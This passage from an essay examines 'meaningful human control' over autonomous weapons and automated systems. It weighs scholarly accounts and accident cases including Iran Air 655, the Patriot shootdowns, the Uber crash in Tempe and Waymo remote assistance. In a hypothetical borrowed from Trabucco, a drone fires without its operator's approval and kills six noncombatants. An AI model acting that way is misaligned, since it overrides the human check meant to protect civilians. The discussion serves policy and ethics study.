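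### Control or judgment

Article 36, a British campaign group, supplied the rival phrase in 2013 by calling for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar, sets out the group's three requirements in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The people responsible for an attack need adequate information about the target area, why each target was suggested and what the weapon will do there. A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the results.

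Trabucco objects that the law of war already requires the information, that requiring a positive action gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful, and that accountability afterwards has no effect on how the weapon behaves. But a state might accept the loss of speed to keep human control. In her third objection, she overlooks that officers who expect to answer for an attack have a reason not to launch a weapon they do not understand.

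The Pentagon kept its wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, American officials avoid the word "control" because it could imply that a weapon must depend on constant human input. The US delegation in Geneva gave the example of an operator who controls every aspect of a weapon but exercises almost no judgment, approving its recommendations by "reflexively pressing a button". A commander can also exercise judgment without controlling the individual attack. She might study a stretch of sea, establish that only enemy warships are in it, and release a missile that will choose one of them during the next hour.

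The button example is a stronger objection to requiring control alone than to Article 36's position, which asked that operators have information as well as act. "Appropriate" is at least as vague as "meaningful". Human Rights Watch asked in 2013 whether one operator could appropriately supervise a dozen weapons, and there is no way to tell from the wording. In 2018 the US government explained that the term was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the circumstances.

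Judgment and control also differ in timing, because a person can exercise good judgment once but control has to last until the damage is done. Suppose a ferry enters the commander's stretch of sea after forty minutes. Her judgment was sound when she made it, but it will not save the passengers unless she can call off the missile or the missile can recognise a ferry. The directive partly accounts for this by requiring a weapon to break off an attack, or ask an operator before continuing, if it cannot finish within the time its commander intended.

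### Delegation, and machines that say no

Adam Elkus argued in *Secret Agent Man* (War on the Rocks, 2015) that the debate had started from the wrong word, because "autonomy" could describe anything from a thermostat to an advanced robot. He thought a simple program that fires on a schedule, regardless of what is in front of it, would be as bad as a sophisticated one that malfunctions. In his view, people really want to prevent unwanted consequences and hold someone responsible for them. They should therefore ask how much authority to delegate to a machine, as officers ask how much to delegate to frightened 18-year-olds with rifles before sending them into battle.

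This question is more useful to a commander than whether a weapon is autonomous, because the answer can depend on the task. A commander might rightly give the same program authority over a minefield at sea and none in a city. But the comparison with soldiers obscures Sparrow's worry about responsibility. A soldier can refuse an unlawful order and stand trial for obeying it. An officer who gives a task to a machine cannot delegate any of the responsibility for it.

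In *Controlling Humans and Machines* (2016), Bryant Walker Smith considered how machines can restrain people, whereas most writers ask how people can restrain machines. A smart lock stops a stranger from firing a gun, and a weapon might use a digital map to block an attack on a hospital. Smith, a law professor who had worked on automated cars, worried that a general principle of human control would count against such devices. He pointed out that few cars have speed limiters or alcohol locks because people prefer to leave drivers their discretion, even though both devices could save many lives.

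Part of the trouble is that "control" can mean full command of a weapon or only the power to stop it. A soldier whose weapon will not fire at hospitals no longer has full command of it, but he can still hold fire whenever he likes. If a person and a machine can each veto an attack, the person can still prevent any attack. He loses only the power to attack when the machine blocks it, which he should not have had when the target is a hospital.

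Smith's second argument is harder for treaty drafters to deal with. It concerns a cluster weapon whose bomblets explode only on tanks, used against a field of ten vehicles, three of them tanks. One could say that a person attacked the whole field and the machine spared seven vehicles, or equally that the person released a weapon and the machine chose three targets. The same tanks explode either way, so a rule that lets machines restrict attacks but not initiate them would allow or forbid the weapon depending on how a lawyer described it. Smith makes the same point about the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches a wide area for enemy radars and dives into them.

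The two descriptions lead to different outcomes if the sensor fails. A weapon that attacks everything except what it recognises as protected will hit all ten vehicles, while one that attacks only what it recognises as a tank will hit none. It also matters whether the person could lawfully have attacked without the machine's help. A pilot who bombs a known tank with a map-based safeguard could lawfully have attacked without it. Someone who releases the cluster weapon over a field of unknown vehicles needs the safeguard to make the attack lawful, and has therefore left the important decision to the machine.

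### Control without a hand on the switch

Pressing a button may be neither sufficient nor necessary for control. *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) developed this idea from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility. On that theory, people have "guidance control" over an action if it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons, whether or not they could have done anything else. A driver who deliberately turns left guides the car even if, unknown to her, the steering would have jammed had she tried to turn right.

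Matthias had taken his idea of control from the same two philosophers. He looked for control in the individual programmer or operator and found too little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven instead considered the whole system of people and machines, and proposed two necessary conditions for control.

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
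- Tracing: it is always possible to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in its design or use, who understands what it can do and their own responsibility for it.

Trabucco's essay contains a good case to test them on, although she uses it for a different purpose. A drone in a remote area detects a vehicle that it identifies as carrying enemy forces. It calculates that the vehicle will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds and asks its operator for permission to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still thinking. With one second left, the drone fires without having received an answer and kills six noncombatants.

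The drone responded to some human reasons. Its planners had allowed strikes only in remote areas, and it fired while the vehicle was still in one. But presumably they asked for an operator's approval so that a person could check who was in danger, and the drone treated the lack of an answer as permission. It would have fired even if the operator had hesitated because she could see children, so it fails the tracking condition.

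Tracing depends on facts that Trabucco leaves open. The deaths are hard to trace to the operator, who had fifteen seconds to answer and had approved nothing. If the planner knew and accepted that the drone would fire without an answer, they trace back to the planner. But a programmer may have chosen that setting for a different kind of mission and never told the planner. In that case, the deaths can't be traced to anyone who understood both the setting and the mission.

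| If nobody answers, the drone | Did the planner know? | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| fires | No | Fails | Fails |
| fires | Yes | Fails | Passes |
| holds its fire | Yes | Passes on this point | Passes |

The operator has the same seat and the same button in all three rows, so her place in the loop does not determine whether either test is met. The second row also shows why tracing is not enough, since six people would be dead even though everyone would know whom to blame.

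Tracking is the more original condition and the harder one to apply. The people who design and deploy a weapon may have conflicting reasons, and someone has to decide whose reasons count. Those reasons can also change. If a government agrees to a ceasefire ten minutes after launching a missile that cannot receive signals, the missile will still be responding to reasons the government no longer has. So a weapon cannot meet the condition for long without a way to update it, unless its task is short or its surroundings are very stable. Something like the off switch therefore returns as one way to keep a machine responsive.

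The Italian scholars Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini took a more practical approach and identified three roles for the human. As a fail-safe actor, a person catches mistakes that a machine would miss. Image-recognition programs have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors that hardly any soldier would make. As an accountability attractor, the person ensures that someone can answer for a violation of the law. As a moral agency enactor, the person ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, decides whether to take a life.

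Amoroso and Tamburrini think the kind of control needed to fill these roles depends on the weapon. A gun that shoots down incoming shells near a base may need less control than a newer version of the Harpy that can search for radars for up to nine hours, during which civilians may arrive. They would require a high level of human control by default and let states agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. This avoids having to define an autonomous weapon first, though states would still have to agree on the exceptions.

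The three roles are not equally durable. Better software would weaken the case for a human fail-safe, just as engineering progress shortened the human column of the Fitts list. A person can also be held accountable without having any control, as the operator with a two-second warning would be. If machines became more accurate than soldiers, only the third role would remain. It depends on the contested belief that being killed by a machine's decision is an affront to human dignity, even if fewer people die.

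Firlej and Taeihagh studied what American officials wrote between 2012 and 2018 and found two kinds of control. Direct control concerns how far a system depends on a person while it runs, for instance whether an operator can override it. Indirect control concerns how far people can trust the system's performance, which they try to ensure beforehand through design and testing. The distinction helps explain two seemingly inconsistent American policies: the Pentagon insisted on human judgment over weapons, while the Department of Transportation stopped assuming that a car needed a human driver. Both wanted people to have some control, but transport officials were more willing to rely on the indirect kind. Several states disagreed and required a safety driver.

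Trust is not the same as control. People trust a bridge without controlling it, and they may trust a badly tested weapon. But those who design and test a machine have real power over it, because they can change it or refuse to release it. They exercise that power over the machine's behaviour in general, usually before anyone knows which vehicle will be on which road. In Trabucco's case, a simple test of what the drone did when nobody answered might have saved six lives, whereas the operator had almost no chance to save them despite having direct control.

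### Whose reasons count

Most of these accounts give up the zero-sum assumption that more machine autonomy means less human control. Improving a drone's ability to recognise people who are surrendering would give the machine more to do and also make it respond better to human reasons. The accounts also set no level of autonomy at which human control ends. A far more autonomous weapon than a landmine could meet the tracking condition, while the landmine, which has almost no autonomy, fails it badly because it responds to a child's foot exactly as it does to a soldier's.

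The distinction between humans and machines survives in accounts of responsibility. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the reasons that count are those of people, and responsibility must trace back to a person, however capable the machine is. For Amoroso and Tamburrini, a machine may share in controlling an attack, but only a human can answer for it. Suchman similarly holds that only humans owe an explanation for what the whole arrangement of humans and machines does.

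Sparrow, at least, argues for doubting that machines can be answerable, rather than ruling it out by definition. He thinks an answerable machine would have to be able to suffer in a way that moved us to sympathy, and we would wrong it if we punished it for something it had not done. He doubts that anyone will build such a machine. But if someone did, its destruction in battle should trouble us as much as the death of a human soldier, and armies would lose their main reason for sending a machine instead.

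## Who was in control in real systems, 1988–2026

Accident investigators often record who could act, what the machine displayed and how many seconds were left. Theories of control mostly lack this evidence. In the best-documented cases, a person was formally in charge of a partly automated system and failed to prevent a death. In driverless taxis, by contrast, software drives and people help from a distance.

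### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missile control and can track many targets at once. Captain Will Rogers decided the aircraft was a threat and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

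Aegis measured the aircraft's height, speed and course, and its recordings later proved accurate. It did not choose the target and could not identify the type of aircraft. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. Rogers heard of a possible threat about four minutes before he decided, and had less than a minute to decide once the aircraft was within about ten miles.

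His crew made two serious mistakes in that time. One operator picked up a military transponder code that Iranian F-14 fighters had been using, and announced an F-14. The code may have come from another aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left his equipment set to the area of the airfield instead of following the airliner. Then a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was diving towards the ship and gaining speed, when the figures at his own station would have shown it climbing. A medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that someone who is sure an attack has begun may reject evidence that does not fit. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence could have checked the altitude on his own console, but he passed the report on as fact.

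Rogers had set his own display to show the gunboats, and the large screens in front of him could not show altitude in real time. The Aegis computers had also caused some confusion. According to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts 2021), a study of air defence systems, Aegis changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and then gave the old number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Rogers did not know this, and anyone who asked about 4474 could have received accurate information about the American aircraft instead of the airliner.

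A nearby American frigate, USS Sides, had no Aegis but received the same radar data over a link. Its captain held his fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter.

Senior officers disagreed about who was to blame. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, supported Rogers's decision but sent the air defence adviser a letter of censure. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle, and the secretary of defense accepted his advice to withdraw the letter. Crist thought the last report of a dive may have been "pivotal", while Crowe doubted that it was decisive. Crowe was not a detached reviewer, because he had originally told the public that the aircraft was diving, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported.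 He concluded that Aegis had "performed as designed", but he also asked for displays showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

Under the categorical distinction, a human was clearly in control, because only a human could decide to fire. But this explains very little, since Rogers had complete authority and was responding to a dive that was not happening. The case also counts against the zero-sum assumption, because the control he lacked had not passed to Aegis, which had the correct altitude but could not act on it.

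### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003 American Patriot crews in Iraq made the opposite mistake to the Vincennes crew's by trusting their computer when it was wrong. The Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its computer classifies objects largely by how they fly and displays them as symbols. In March one Patriot classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not respond to the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, and the battery fired. On 2 April Patriots shot down an American F-18. The Patriot had 11 engagements in that campaign, and these two killed three airmen.

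British investigators found that the crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute to decide. Bode and Watts add that a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh from training made the decision. A minute is long by the standards of air defence, but the crew had little to check the missile symbol against. The criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so more flight paths counted as missiles than the situation required. The identification equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises, and advisers to the Pentagon were "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

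Crews had also learned to trust the system. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. But accepting the output is sometimes reasonable. If a computer labels 100 objects as missiles and is right about 95 of them, an operator who cannot tell which 5 are wrong will make the fewest errors by accepting every label. More scepticism would help only if the operator had another source of information or knew where the computer tends to fail. The US Army knew about the classification problems, but according to Bode and Watts it promised a technical fix instead of warning the crews.

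E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* contrasts the Patriot crews with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 rightly doubted a computer's warning of an American nuclear attack. Petrov doubted it because the computer reported only a handful of missiles, and he expected a real first strike to involve many more.

Accounts of the Patriot disagree on whether its crew were in the loop or on it. E-International Relations places them in the loop because they made the launch decision. Bode and Watts report that American forces used the Patriot in automatic mode, in which it can fire without further human action once the crew have made it ready. That would put the crew on the loop, with a veto. In the British summary, however, the crew launched the missile at the Tornado. The disagreement matters less than it seems to, because the lieutenant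 would have had the same misleading symbol under either arrangement and no good way to question it. Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before such systems fire, but it has never defined the phrase. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for many years, thought that in practice a "warm body" at the console was enough.

The British board blamed several factors, including the classification criteria, the firing rules, the crew's training, the identification procedures and the Tornado's transponder. After the shootdowns, commanders required Patriot crews to get specific permission from the air force before engaging. Hawley complained that this "took Patriot out of the fight", since a ballistic missile may land before anyone answers the request. The new rule better protected friendly pilots from human and machine error, but it put the people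 targeted by ballistic missiles at greater risk.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

Uber's test car had a much simpler task than a Patriot, and its operator only had to watch the road and take over if necessary. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at 45 miles per hour when Elaine Herzberg began to cross the road, pushing a bicycle. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

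*Blind Spot*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the software restarted its tracking each time it reclassified her, so it had no history from which to work out that she was moving into the car's lane. Smart Cities Dive reports that the system recognized an emergency at 1.2 seconds. The distances below are estimates from the recorded speeds.

| Seconds before impact | Event | Distance left |
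|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Sensors detect Herzberg | about 110 m |
| 1.5 | Software plans to steer around her as a stationary object | 27 m |
| 1.2 | Software recognises an emergency | 21 m |
| 1.0 | Operator looks back at the road | 18 m |
| 0.2 | Car alerts the operator | 3.5 m |
| 0.02 | Operator begins to steer | under 0.5 m |

Someone watching the road could have prevented the collision by starting to react at least 3 seconds before it, assuming that a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and that hard braking slows the car by 7 metres per second every second. At 45 miles per hour, or 20 metres per second, the car covers 30 metres during the reaction and another 20² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres while braking. Without braking, it would cover those 59 metres in about 3 seconds. This is consistent with the NTSB's finding that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make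 it less severe.

By the same reckoning, the alert came 2.8 seconds too late. An operator who relied only on the car's warnings and reacted perfectly would still have hit Herzberg at full speed. The software could have braked sooner than the operator. If it had applied the brakes fully 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have been travelling at roughly 11 miles per hour when it reached her, instead of 39. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the actual speed would have been higher, but the reduction might have saved her life.

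Uber did not allow its system to brake hard merely to soften a crash that it could no longer avoid, and relied on the operator instead. *Blind Spot* attributes the restriction to erratic behaviour by the emergency functions. Uber also kept Volvo's own emergency braking switched off while the computer was driving. For the last second or so, the software had the information but was not allowed to brake fully, while the operator, who was allowed to, had hardly any time. It is therefore hard to maintain that exactly one of them was in control.

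In Tempe, there was a break in human control about 3 seconds before impact, but not because the car crossed a threshold of autonomy. It was as autonomous 1 second before impact as 5 seconds before, and only the remaining time had changed.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by her phone. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video. But the board called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that comes from watching a machine that usually works. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators as contributing causes, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. A second person would have had no more power over the car than the operator,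 but might have noticed that she was looking down.

### Who absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe accidents with automated systems in which a human who had little control over what happened takes the blame. This protects the reputation of the technology and its builders, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing some of the force of a crash. The human closest to the accident is the easiest to blame, because investigators can point to a button that person failed to press.

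The aftermath in Tempe looks like an example. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and a year later they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. But the case is less clear than critics of Uber might like, because until about 3 seconds before impact the operator could have prevented the death by doing the one thing her job required. It is unfair that she alone faced charges, given how Uber had designed the job, but she shared responsibility for the death.

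The destruction of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 fits Elish's description better. An Iranian missile crew shot the plane down near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. According to Bode and Watts, who rely mostly on Iranian statements and outside experts, superiors had told the crew to expect cruise missiles, and the crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar and could not reach their commanders for permission. Iranian officials attributed the disaster to human error, and a general said that if there was a mistake, one of his own people had made it. This was true but incomplete, because other people had kept civilian flights running and sent the crew into position without reliable information about those flights.

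After the Vincennes incident, by contrast, Crowe defended the operators as well as the machine and put most of the blame on Iran. Blame does not always fall on the nearest operator, and can fall on someone outside the organisation.

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" is useful only if how much control the person had has been established separately. Otherwise any negligent operator could claim to be in one. Calculating what the person could have done at each second is a reasonable way to establish this, though it will miss the earlier decisions that determined how much time the person had to act.

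### What 28 air defence systems can show

Because accidents are exceptional, Bode and Watts also examined ordinary equipment. They catalogued 28 air defence systems, ranging from short-range guns on ships to interceptors for ballistic missiles, which at least 60 states have operated. For each system they described the automated functions and how upgrades had changed them. Where they could, they recorded how quickly it can fire after detecting a target and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough indications of how little opportunity a person has to intervene. They then studied five failures in detail: the two airliner shootdowns and two Patriot shootdowns already described, and the loss of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Buk missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in 2014.

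Several of the short-range systems reportedly respond in about six seconds in automatic mode. The Russian S-400 can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. Bode and Watts conclude that successive upgrades have moved operators from controlling weapons to supervising them, a role that is both minimal and "impossibly complex". The operator has almost nothing to do most of the time, but must understand the computer well enough to overrule it within seconds. In their view, this often makes human control meaningless. They add that states have quietly come to accept such arrangements as normal, which could undermine any treaty that requires meaningful control.

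They would require a human supervisor to understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, to know enough about the situation, and to be able to question the machine's choice. The lieutenant in Iraq met none of these sensible requirements.

The evidence for the general conclusion is weaker. Bode and Watts relied on public sources, including manufacturers' brochures, and they acknowledge that companies may exaggerate what a weapon can do and that governments keep the details secret. Outsiders also seldom know the rules of engagement, and a weapon with an automatic mode may rarely be used in that mode. Bode and Watts call their entries indicative rather than definite.

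They also chose the failures because these were prominent and well documented, which makes it impossible to say how often operators fail. Suppose that air defence computers wrongly identify 100 harmless aircraft as threats, and operators overrule 98 of the errors. The other two aircraft are shot down and become famous. Anyone who studied only those two would find that operators failed every time, although they had prevented nearly all the deaths. A catalogue of equipment cannot correct this, because it does not record when operators overruled the computer.

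Response time is also an imperfect measure, because it indicates how fast the machine can act, not how long a person has to decide. The Patriot crew had a minute, and Rogers had about four. Two of the five failures may not be mainly about automation. The launcher that destroyed Flight 17 was probably working without its usual command vehicle and radar, and Bode and Watts themselves think the Iranian crew were probably operating in manual mode. Showing that automation has reduced human control also requires knowing how much control people had before. A 1960s gun crew facing a missile flying just above the waves made every decision themselves, but they might not have been able to hit it.

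The study's five accidents are enough to establish a more modest claim, that a person can hold a veto but lack the means to use it well.

### Taxis that ask for help

A driverless taxi has no operator at the wheel to blame, but it can send a request for help to remote staff when it gets stuck. SAE, the standards body that defines the levels of driving automation, distinguishes between remote driving, in which a person steers and brakes the car, and remote assistance, in which a person only gives it information or advice.

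Waymo, the largest American operator, says its staff assist its cars. A car at a blocked street might send pictures with a question about which lane is open. A worker answers or proposes a path, and the software decides whether the path is safe to drive. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 such workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one worker for every 43 cars. If an average request took one minute, a worker could handle 60 an hour, or about 1.4 per car at most. The real rate may be far lower. Cruise, a rival that later closed, said in 2023 that its cars were getting remote help 2 to 4 per cent of the time.

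People can be very important to a system even if they rarely help it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. The company said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. With one worker for every 43 cars and one minute per request, the last car would wait 43 minutes for an answer if all 43 asked at once.

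These cars are under machine control by the usual test, but on that day some of them would not cross a junction until a human answered their request, and a wrong answer can be dangerous. In January 2024 a Waymo car in San Francisco ran a red light after a remote worker reportedly gave it a mistaken instruction. Without touching the brakes or steering, the worker influenced the outcome more than the operator in Tempe, who could have used both.

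A taxi also has an advantage over a missile, because it can usually stop and wait. Stopping blocks the road, but it can allow a minute for a decision that would otherwise have to be made in a fraction of a second. This works badly on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine, but for most problems it gives a remote operator who is busy with other cars enough time to help.

The last person to operate a system does not have to be the one held responsible for what it does. Since July 2026, a California law has allowed police who see a driverless car break a traffic rule to issue a notice to the company. This makes a remote worker who never sees the junction less likely to become a moral crumple zone (a person blamed for a failure they had little control over), at least for traffic offences.

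### Bad design, or a bad distinction?

Defenders of the distinction between human and machine control can accept everything in these inquiries. In their view, Uber, the US Army and the navy promised that a human would be in control and then failed to ensure this. These defenders would blame confusing screens, inadequate training and careless management, and would keep the distinction as the standard for recognising the failure.

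Much evidence supports this reading. The captain of the Sides judged the same radar data correctly. The Vincennes disaster led to seven years of research and a redesign of the Aegis displays. Fortune reported that Uber told investigators its later software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before impact, though this was the company's claim about its own product. None of these improvements required giving up on human control.

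Better design has limits, however. Even with a better display, a Patriot crew would not have time to telephone the air force about a ballistic missile that is about to land. Training only partly solves the problem Bainbridge identified in 1983, that people are bad at watching for rare events.

All the fatal systems failed to meet a good standard, which is that someone with enough authority, information and time should always be able to prevent a disaster. But that standard, unlike the categorical distinction, does not require that only one party be in control. Uber's design came close to following the categorical distinction. The software drove, and the human alone had to deal with any crash it could not avoid. Uber chose this design for practical rather than philosophical reasons, but as a result nobody braked. After the crash, Uber allowed Volvo's emergency braking to work while its own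 software was driving, with the operator still able to take over. The NTSB approved, because a mistake by one of them no longer left the car without another means of stopping.

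## The dispute over autonomous weapons, 2018–2026

After the crash in Tempe, Uber made its test cars safer by giving them a second way to stop. Weapons are a harder case because an operator must be able to stop the machine and also judge whether to kill someone. Since 2018, scholars have disagreed about whether better design can allow for that judgment and whether anyone needs to exercise it once a weapon is running. Meanwhile, diplomats drafted a text on "human judgement and control" that states on both sides could accept.

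### Three limits on the operator

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, doubts that people can make moral decisions with AI-supported weapons, even if a person has to approve every attack. She rejects the common view that a weapon is a tool and that its user therefore stays in charge. *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* gives her full argument, expanding her 2018 post on the ICRC's blog, *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*.

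One of Schwarz's examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme meant to let the crews of ground vehicles find, identify and attack targets three times as fast as they can by hand. The software picks out "objects of interest" from sensor data, and a soldier chooses among them and fires. The soldier is in the loop by the usual test, but Schwarz argues that cognitive, epistemic and temporal limits leave the soldier little real control.

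The cognitive limit arises because people handle routine events with quick, automatic reasoning, which fills gaps in the evidence and ignores what is missing. They can override this reasoning by deliberating, but seldom do so when working with a computer that is fast and usually right. Schwarz accepts that training might help, but engineers keep updating the software. An operator who has learned that it mistakes tractors for tanks at dusk may find that the new version makes mistakes in the rain instead.

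The epistemic limit concerns what the operator can know. Suppose a commander orders attacks that put dark-skinned people at greater risk. An operator who knows the commander may suspect prejudice and object, but if recognition software has the same bias, its recommendations look like any others. The temporal limit, which Wiener described in 1960, is that a machine may act before anyone can work out whether to stop it.

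The Patriot shootdowns support what Schwarz writes about automatic reasoning, but the evidence on what operators can know is more mixed. She cites a program that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues built it in 2016 and deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice. Of 27 students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted the program when they saw only its answers. Only 3 did after the researchers showed them which parts of each picture it had relied on. So explanations can help, though a crew in battle has less time to study them than the students did.

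Control does not always require understanding. Schwarz mentions the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs wiped about 600 points off the Dow Jones index within minutes, for reasons that took years to establish. A Chicago exchange's computers automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover, before anyone understood the crash. A similar pause would help with a drone that can circle and wait, but not with a missile about to hit.

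Software that finds targets faster can leave people more or less time to decide whether to fire, depending on how an army uses the time saved. Suppose a crew working by hand needs 24 seconds to find and identify a target and 6 seconds to decide whether to fire. If software does the first part in 4 seconds, the crew can take 20 seconds to decide and still be faster than before. The army might instead keep the decision at 6 seconds, or cut it to 2 because an enemy has the same equipment. Competition therefore gives armies a motive to shorten decisions, even though the software doesn't require it.

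If Schwarz is right, one can build a simple argument for a ban:

1. Nobody should use a weapon that people cannot meaningfully control.
2. People cannot meaningfully control weapons that use AI to select targets.
3. Therefore nobody should use such weapons.

Many campaigners accept the first premise, and Schwarz's article gives reasons for the second, but she does not draw the conclusion herself. She considers meaningful human control a useful legal safeguard and warns only against mistaking it for a guarantee that someone is making a moral decision. The second premise is also very general, and her reasons for it are much stronger for picking out fighters in a crowd than for picking out warships on an empty sea.

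The argument also covers more systems than most proposed bans. ATLAS is not an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, because a soldier fires the gun, so a treaty that banned only weapons that fire by themselves would not cover it. But Schwarz's doubts still apply to ATLAS if the soldier merely accepts what the screen recommends.

Schwarz writes that agency is spread through a system of people and machines, but she also insists that moral agency belongs entirely to the human. On her account, operators lose control that no machine gains, because the machine is incapable of the moral judgment they fail to exercise. Even someone who shares all her fears about AI therefore has a reason to doubt the zero-sum assumption that machines gain whatever control humans lose.

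### An 83 per cent target

*Meaningful human control and complex human machine assemblages* (Hälterlein and Weber, 2024) examines the Future Combat Air System, a European project whose design was supposed to preserve human control. The project aims to link crewed fighters, drones and a shared data network from about 2040. In 2019 Airbus and a German research institute set up a working group on its ethics. The group wanted to keep the whole system under an informed and accountable operator. A demonstrator, with scenarios developed in consultation with the German armed forces, shows how this might work.

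The operator's task is to destroy enemy air defences, and the screen shows an aerial picture of two vehicles. The software calculates an 83 per cent probability that one is an SA-22, a Russian anti-aircraft system. It draws red squares around what it identifies as a cannon and a radar, and shows green ticks beside the rules of engagement and signals intelligence. The operator can click to review the result or investigate further.

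Hälterlein and Weber argue that this forces the operator either to check every result and lose most of the speed that justified the software, or to trust the software without checking. If there were 40 vehicles and each check took 15 seconds, checking them all would take ten minutes. Checking only the 8 about which the software was least certain would take two minutes, but it would miss the most dangerous cases, in which the software was confident and wrong.

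They also suspect that an exact percentage makes the software look more objective than it is. The number can also be misleading. Suppose engineers test the software on 100 SA-22s and 100 other vehicles, and it labels 83 of the SA-22s and 17 of the others as SA-22s, so 83 of its 100 SA-22 labels are right. An army then uses it over a region with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are SA-22s. The software again finds 83 of them, but it also mislabels 17 per cent of the other 9,900 vehicles, or 1,683. Only about 5 per cent of its SA-22 labels are now right, though the software is the same. Designers could correct the figure if they knew how common SA-22s were in the region, but in a war they would have to guess.

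Over a busy street, the software would also need a cut-off to decide which vehicles to highlight. A low cut-off highlights more harmless vehicles, and a high one misses more real targets. Hälterlein and Weber call the choice arbitrary, but it need not be. If *F* is the harm of highlighting a harmless vehicle and *M* the harm of missing a target, the designer should highlight a vehicle only if the probability that it is a target exceeds

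*F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the cut-off should be 90 per cent, and the vehicle on the demonstrator's screen would not qualify. The formula does not determine how to weigh a busload of civilians against a surviving missile launcher, so whoever sets the cut-off has to decide that, probably months before the attack. That person may affect who dies more than the operator does.

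Hälterlein and Weber conclude that meaningful control is impossible unless armies give up the speed they want from automation, and that even then it does not seem feasible. Their reasons make the first claim plausible. The second goes well beyond their evidence, which consists of a demonstrator and some general research on automation bias. They do not report a test of how operators performed with more time.

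Their broader theoretical argument, following Suchman, is that people and machines shape each other so thoroughly that it makes little sense to treat either as a separate, autonomous entity, as the terms "autonomous weapon" and "meaningful human control" do. They add that the relationship is unequal, and leave open how to hold anyone accountable within it. This argument alone cannot show that control is impossible. Airline pilots also depend on their equipment, yet Hutchins found that they control an aircraft's speed very well. In the combat system, the threat to control comes from time pressure combined with software that nobody can question properly.

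### Spreading agency, or widening control

Ingvild Bode, who co-wrote the study of air defence systems, is more interested in reform. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy brief for the Canadian think tank CIGI, she looks beyond weapons to software that helps officers make decisions. Such software may summarise data, predict what an enemy will do or recommend a course of action.

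In Bode's view, British and American military plans treat this software as a tool under human direction and divide tasks according to what people and machines each do best, much as the Fitts list did. She argues that working with the software changes how people decide, so agency arises from the interaction and belongs to neither alone. An officer who sees only the targets a program has nominated can choose among them but not pick one the program left out.

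Bode represents distributed agency as a spectrum from human to machine agency. She advises armies to place their practices on it, decide which positions are acceptable for which tasks, and write guidelines accordingly. She suggests that a practice near the machine end may be tolerable for processing data but more troubling for nominating targets. Her advice is useful because it directs attention to decisions that officers make long before anyone fires.

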